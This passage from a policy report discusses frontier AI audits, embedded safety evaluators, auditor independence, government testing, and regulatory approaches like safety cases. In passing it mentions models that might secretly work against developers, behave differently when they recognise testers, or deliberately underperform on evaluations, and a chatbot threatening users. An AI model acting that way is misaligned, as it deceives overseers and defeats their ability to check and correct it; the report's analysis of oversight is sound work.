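so about three times in four they would find nothing wrong. If the company chose the five systems, the odds could be much worse. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error: the auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the company.

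The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, level 1 was already achievable in January 2026 and level 2 would be by the middle of the year, while the top two levels were not yet feasible but might be in 2027 with heavy investment. Its very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000–600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing power, so cost is a weak excuse for a shallow audit. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that would benefit from more demand for audits.

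Any of the four levels would satisfy the accord. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have about 20 working days before the board committees are due to meet, so the first reviews can draw on at most a level 1 audit unless the company hired its auditor well before the deadline.

At any level, an auditor also needs criteria for what counts as enough evidence. Brundage and colleagues found no set of criteria for frontier AI that was universally accepted or sufficiently detailed. For now, they suggest combining regulations, international standards, industry practice and the company's own commitments, with experts filling the gaps. Two good auditors could therefore examine the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

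### Who sets the terms

Earlier in September, Dario Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work within AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". Within days, outside evaluators and OpenAI had each published terms for such work.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, set out the evaluators' terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Constantin's *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (2026) describes OpenAI's document, and Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* summarises the document's principles.

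| Subject | AI Evaluator Forum | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who do similar risk work, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and others | Proportionate, within legal, security and intellectual property limits |
| Scope | Several organisations covering the main risks, free to report where they disagree | Clearly defined claims, agreed in advance; several assessors with different expertise |
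| Publication | Evaluators keep full editorial control; companies may redact only for a limited time and for listed reasons | Companies get time to fix problems first and may request redactions |
| Independence | No ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them, no payment that depends on the findings | Assessors must be competent and independent |

The letter's signatories also want evaluators to have protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unwelcome finding.

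The two sides are closer on redaction than they might seem. The Forum would let companies protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, which covers most of what a company would have good reason to hide. Giving a company time to fix a flaw before publication is also sensible if criminals could otherwise exploit it immediately.

The more important disagreement is about scope. OpenAI wants assessors to examine safety claims, which it defines as specific assertions about a model that evidence can test. A claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. This gives an auditor something definite to check, which the accord does not. But a company that chooses the claims can leave out the ones it would fail. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and widen an inquiry when they find something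 unexpected. OpenAI does say that access should let assessors identify risks it has missed, so the scope of an audit depends largely on what happens when an assessor asks to look beyond the agreed claims.

### The first evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic gave METR the broadest access so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

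Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A statement that "independent evaluators" reviewed a model could therefore describe very different arrangements.

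On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the work to its commitments under the accord. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

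Some of this clearly bears on whether controls work, especially Apollo's question about detection. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main job of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomes the agreements as a first step, since no law required them.

Former staff and outside researchers said that OpenAI had retreated from Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to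 confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. This is a safeguard, but employees with bad news may still be reluctant to contact Apollo because the process ends with the company's lawyers.

OpenAI replied, correctly, that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and said it expects to deepen the relationships and help establish best practices. Lofgren had used the lack of standards to argue against a law; OpenAI used it to explain why its assessors got less than its chief executive had promised. An agreed minimum for access would have made that explanation harder to defend. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of the work and in many cases approves individual members of the teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published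 terms support most of the article's objections.

### Capture, redaction and a shortage of auditors

Access can also weaken an auditor's independence. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo thinks auditors need to talk to people more than they need documents, but warns that auditors who share an office and go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". She also expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial rather than technical, even though Amodei had ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

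Companies could limit capture by rotating auditors and by having a second organisation check their work. Keeping auditors outside the building would be worse, because they would mainly see what the company chose to send them.

A more ordinary conflict of interest is financial. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is evaluating Anthropic's models, while Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other companies. That relationship would probably disqualify Accenture under the Forum's conditions. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free computing power and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

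Rules bar many financial auditors from earning more than about 10–15% of their fees from one client. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors could meet that limit, because these auditors have so few possible clients. An auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its income from each company. It would need other work, or payment from a source the companies do not control. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on new ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026, the accord's deadline for companies to hire auditors.

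The field is also very small. NPR cites an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, since nobody can audit a job they do not understand. People with that knowledge have often worked for an AI company or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but let other team members hold them if they disclose it. That is a reasonable compromise for a few years, though it would look bad if an audit missed the cause of a disaster.

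Evaluators already struggle with the work they have. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, says evaluators often need at least 20, the same period as in the EU's code of practice. SecureBio had to narrow its assessment. It disclosed all this because it follows AEF-1, so readers could at least give the result less weight. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and another researcher had six days in OpenAI's offices to investigate, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they handed most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. More auditors would ease the workload, but they wouldn't stop models from behaving differently when they recognise a tester.

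### Government testers

A government can test models without depending on developers for income, and it can use secret information about weapons that private auditors cannot see. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the US testing centre, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the centre can run some tests in classified settings.

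These agreements are voluntary, and the centre cannot block a release. Its tests also measure something different from the accord's audits, so a company could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, CAISI might find that a model can write working attack software, while the auditor should find out whether the company would notice the model using it.

CAISSI's duties include helping industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST, so CAISSI could draft the missing audit standard or at least publish criteria for auditors. The signatories instead promised to establish standards among themselves. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system of government reviews before release, but in August officials told companies that they would not publish its framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies that have not seen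 the framework might be unwilling to join, and outside auditors without access to it cannot use its methods.

Britain has taken a more conventional route. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute set out a plan to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. The plan will not help companies that must hire an auditor by 31 December, but it could give later auditors guidance that was not written by a developer.

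### The German boiler inspectors

Private inspection has worked before without a law to require it. A boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim in 1865, and the next year local boiler owners founded an association to inspect their boilers regularly. Owners in other parts of Germany copied it, and from the early 1870s German authorities began to exempt members' boilers from official inspections. The associations eventually became the TÜV companies, which still inspect cars and machinery.

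The inspectors worked for the association, so an owner who disliked a report could not simply replace the engineer who wrote it. Owners also had good reason to want accurate reports, because an explosion could destroy their factory and kill their workers. If an inspector passed an unsafe boiler, it might well burst and expose the mistake.

The accord's signatories could copy the first of these arrangements by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the auditors. That would reduce the auditors' financial dependence on the companies and the companies' temptation to seek a lenient auditor. The other conditions are harder to reproduce. Much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people outside the company, and a poor audit might go unnoticed for years. Boiler inspectors could also fill a boiler with water, raise the pressure above its normal working level and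 look for leaks. AI auditors have no comparable way to test a company's controls under more strain than they will face in use.

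## Ways to regulate before the tests are settled

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire auditors before anyone had written a standard to audit against. Regulators of older technologies also acted before their standards were complete. A complete standard has a named hazard, a quantity that tracks it, a test method with a known margin of error, a threshold, a competent tester and a legal consequence.

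| Case | What was missing | What the regulator used instead | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair dryers, before 2011 | A specific legal consequence | A general power over defective products, backed by the industry's own standard | 30 recalls, then a binding rule |
| Aircraft software | A test method able to measure very rare failures | Rules on how developers write and check code | A long record of use, but 737 MAX software that correctly followed unsafe requirements |
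| Boeing 787 batteries, 2007 | An agreed test method | A rule for one aircraft, stating the results it had to achieve | Certification in 2011, two battery failures and a grounding in 2013 |
| Reactors, 1954–75 | A measured risk and a threshold for it | Specified worst-case accidents, safety margins and layers of protection | Operators unprepared for a small leak at Three Mile Island, where containment held |
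| Medicines, 1962–70 | An exact test method and a threshold | A duty on companies to prove that their drugs worked | More controlled trials, slow enforcement and fewer new drugs |
| Airbags, 1971–72 | A test method with repeatable results | A promise to specify the crash dummy later | A court sent the rule back; airbags became compulsory in the 1990s |
| California's SB 1047 | A quantity, a test method and a threshold | A duty of reasonable care, with outside guidance to consider | A veto |
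| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Most of the standards for methods and thresholds | Postponement | Duties due to start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, frontier models | A quantity, a test method and a threshold | A code of practice that refers to the "state of the art" | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | A quantity, a test method and a threshold | Companies' own published rules, which they must follow | A reporting duty in California that did not cover the Hugging Face attack |
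| White House accord | A quantity, a test method, a threshold and a legal consequence | Voluntary outside audits | Auditors due a month before the standards |

Regulators named a hazard in every case, but they most often lacked a test method. In aviation, nuclear power and medicines, they could refuse approval while they worked out what evidence to accept, so the company bore much of the burden of the uncertainty. Frontier AI developers can usually release a model unless someone shows that they have broken a rule, so the public bears more of that burden.

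### Rules on results, methods and management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. In a meat plant, a rule on results might limit the bacteria in the finished product, while a rule on methods might require a particular way of cleaning the equipment. A management-based rule requires the plant to work out where contamination could enter and make its own plan to prevent it.

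If officials can measure the result at low cost, they can set a limit and let each company find the cheapest way to meet it. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, officials can find a method that works and require everyone to use it. If neither condition holds, management-based rules have the strongest theoretical case.

Frontier AI fits that last description fairly well. Nobody can measure how much a model contributes to a catastrophe that has not happened. The leading developers are few and broadly similar, but their technology changes quickly, so a method that worked on last year's models may not work on this year's.

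American meat inspection shows how a management-based rule can work. For most of the twentieth century, inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which often misses microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told plants to identify each point where they could control a hazard, set a limit there, monitor it and correct any breach. Plants choose their own limits without advance approval, but officials can read the records, take their own samples and act against a plant that ships contaminated meat. California's SB 53 also makes companies follow their own plans, but the state does not test models, and releasing a dangerous one is not in itself a violation.

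A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires even less. Companies must write a plan for using fewer chemicals and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they do not have to carry it out, and the public cannot read it. The idea is that managers who have to study a problem may find savings they would not otherwise look for. That can work for chemicals, because waste costs the company money. It is less promising for catastrophic AI risk, because a developer that delays a release for more testing pays for the delay while most of the benefit goes to other people.

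Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that these strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main way to protect the environment.

### From principles to rules

A legislature also has to decide how specific its rules should be. It could require only that frontier models be safe, or it could prescribe the exact protocol for testing them. Specific rules give companies more certainty than general principles, and are easier to follow and cheaper to enforce. But they go out of date sooner and encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule rather than its purpose.

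*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with principles, closely overseeing how companies apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. Regulators would then write more specific rules as good practice emerged. In aviation, where this arrangement is mature, the regulation states safety targets in words and a separate guide gives the numbers.

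The most general rule on evaluations would require developers to test models by adequate methods. A more specific rule would name the dangerous abilities to test for, involve independent testers and require developers to consider the results when deciding whether to release a model. The most specific would prescribe a whole testing regime. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues advised even voluntary standards bodies against this, arguing that developers knew best how to draw out their own models' abilities. They thought the law could already specify the kinds of information that developers must report.

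Their advice assumes, among other things, that many safety practices are new and that regulators lack expertise. Both are less true than they were. The government institutes have agreed on how to run benchmarks, and the US government's testing centre has completed dozens of evaluations. A regulator could now reasonably require developers to repeat each test, keep full logs and give outside evaluators a minimum number of days. But it still could not prescribe a reliable test of how much a model helps someone build a weapon.

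Somebody also has to turn the principles into rules, which can take years. The FDA took almost eight to define an adequate drug trial. A legislature can force a decision by setting a review date, by which officials must reconsider a rule, or an expiry date, when the rule lapses unless the legislature renews it. The fees that drug companies pay towards FDA reviews have had expiry dates since 1992. Congress renews the fees about every five years, and the agency accepts new performance goals each time.

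An expiry date does not guarantee that lawmakers will rethink a law, however. Congress passed the Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear accident insurance in 1957 and meant it to last ten years, but has kept renewing it, most recently for another 40 years. An expiry date also lets opponents end a law by doing nothing. Expiry dates therefore suit details that go out of date quickly, such as a computing threshold, better than the basic duty to assess a model's risks.

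### If-then commitments

Under the if-then commitments in developers' safety frameworks, a dangerous ability triggers stronger safeguards or a pause. In an example from a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, the trigger is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice, and must store it where terrorists very probably could not steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not even keep the model.

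People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does. But someone has to decide whether a model gives an attacker a "substantial chance", and developers' tests often cannot settle that. Several companies have therefore added safeguards when they could not rule out the ability. This is safer, but if the tests stop being informative, every new model will trigger the safeguards.

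In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) pointed out that understanding AI risk properly could take decades, and he did not expect the first safety commitments to be rigorous. He wanted companies to publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with software, and suggested that critics look at how often companies revised them. Software is an imperfect comparison, because a company that releases a bad product soon hears from its customers, whereas a bad safety commitment may cause no visible trouble until there is an accident. Companies can also weaken their commitments when they revise them.

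Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, supported the change. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky now thinks the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake.

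Nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up. Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Because the company had not promised to pause, nobody outside it could have counted on it to do so.

The argument about competitors is also much weaker against a law that binds them all. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

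### What an imperfect test can trigger

An invented example shows what a law can reasonably do with an unreliable test. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Not dangerous | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

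About 30% of flagged models are dangerous (4 / 13.5), compared with about 1% of cleared models (1 / 86.5).

A law that banned every flagged model would block more than two harmless models for each dangerous one, so the test cannot justify a ban by itself. It works much better as a trigger for closer scrutiny, because experts could concentrate on 13 or 14 models instead of 100, and four of the five dangerous ones would be among them.

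Suppose the experts run a second test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, and the law bans only models that fail both. The law would ban 3.2 dangerous models and about one harmless one, so 77% of the banned models would be dangerous. But developers would release 1.8 dangerous models instead of one. Real tests are also rarely independent, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the other.

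Whether a 1% miss is tolerable depends on how large the harm could be. Suppose a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster after release. If the disaster would cost $10 million, the expected loss from each cleared model is about $12,000, which a developer could insure against. At $100 billion, the expected loss is about $116 million, and almost any further test would be worth paying for.

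The figures also depend on what share of models are dangerous, which nobody knows. If half were dangerous, about 89% of flagged models would be dangerous, but so would 18% of cleared ones. As models become more capable and more of them are dangerous, a pass on the same test becomes less reassuring.

### Safety cases

A regulator can ask for a safety case instead of a test score. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

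Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and offers a low score on 300 biology questions as evidence. The developer also has to explain why a model that fails those questions would be no help in a laboratory, and how it knows that the model was not deliberately underperforming. Reviewers can find flaws in that explanation even without an agreed test.

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety-critical systems at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. AI safety cases mostly try to justify releasing a finished model. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and its performance in tests is only part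 of the evidence. An equivalent case for a frontier model would cover developers' decisions before and during training, such as changing the training methods to limit the model's knowledge of weapons.

The paper also criticises an AI safety case in which no argument connected the evidence to the claim that the system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The researchers warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

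AI developers have a partial excuse for short safety cases. An engineer can usually say what a valve or sensor contributes to safety, but nobody can trace most of a model's behaviour to particular training decisions. A longer safety case would therefore give reviewers more to check but might not be much more convincing.

A safety case is most likely to offer safety only on paper if the company that wrote it also judges it. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. A regulator with the power to reject weak safety cases would help, but it would need staff able to identify them.

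Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety arguments into fixed standards, because each argument should suit a particular system and use. This limits how far regulators can move from principles to rules. Regulators could standardise the tests that supply the evidence, but if they standardised the argument too, developers would soon treat it as a form to fill in.

### The evidence dilemma

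Policymakers have to choose among these approaches while AI develops faster than researchers can study its effects. Early rules may be useless, but waiting for evidence may leave people unprotected. SB 53 was meant to ease this evidence dilemma.

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" policies only when the evidence of risk meets a high standard. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that setting the standard too high makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth, so a good record can also mislead. Lawyers advise companies not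 to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. Some evidence will therefore never exist unless the law requires companies to record it.

Casper and colleagues also describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. They print statements from those debates beside a passage from the letter that Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote against SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages sound alike, but that shows only that people can use a demand for evidence to delay regulation. The tobacco statement dates from 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas Lofgren had no comparable finding about AI.

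Their argument is more useful where it distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, commission outside risk assessments or report incidents. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce evidence.

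The paper lists 15 process measures and compares seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. None of the seven gave courts the power to compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors', which SB 1047 would have done.

A law can both specify the evidence companies must collect and ban them from selling a product without it, as the 1962 drug amendments did for new drugs. Process rules can miss important evidence. Casper and colleagues call the downside of such rules negligible compared with the risks of AI, but a badly drafted reporting duty can make a government think it is well informed when it is not.

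The two sides are closer than they appear. In their 2025 report for California, Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as observed harm. They recommend outside evaluations, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which are on Casper's list. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model.

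### Whether early rules speed up standards or freeze them

Early rules have sometimes produced better tests quickly. The 1962 drug law gave companies a reason to pay for controlled trials. American car safety officials adopted a properly specified crash dummy eight months after a court refused to enforce their rule without one. Drafting the EU's safety code for frontier models took nine months, compared with an average of about three years for a harmonised European standard.

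Voluntary rules can spread too. Anthropic says that its 2023 policy prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks, and California and New York later wrote the idea into law. Anthropic has an interest in claiming the credit, but it also reported, as Mowshowitz recounts, that the policy did not create a consensus about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology. The policy encouraged other companies to write down their procedures, which is easier than agreeing on how to measure danger.

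There is also evidence that early rules can preserve bad methods. American regulators did not allow a gentler airbag test until 1997, four years after confirming that a passenger airbag had killed a child. Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar problem in pollution control, where companies that had to install particular equipment relied on it instead of looking for ways to use fewer polluting chemicals. Schuett and colleagues expect detailed AI rules to have the same effect, because a developer that must use a particular safety method has less reason to invent a better one.

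Doing nothing can also entrench bad practice, because companies' habits may become the standard while a government waits. The state laws on frontier AI already build on the safety frameworks that companies wrote for themselves. Bommasani and colleagues point to the internet, where early technical and policy choices shaped what came later, and conclude that governments should assess risks while the design can still change.

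None of these examples is a controlled experiment, and the crash dummy case supports both sides, since the court's ruling led to a reliable dummy that was then used in a poor test for two decades. But the examples suggest that a legal duty to produce evidence stays useful longer than any particular test. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, became nearly useless for comparing leading models in about three years, so a statute that named a benchmark would probably need amending within a few years. A regulator could replace the benchmark much faster if the statute required only adequate testing and left the choice of tests to official guidance.
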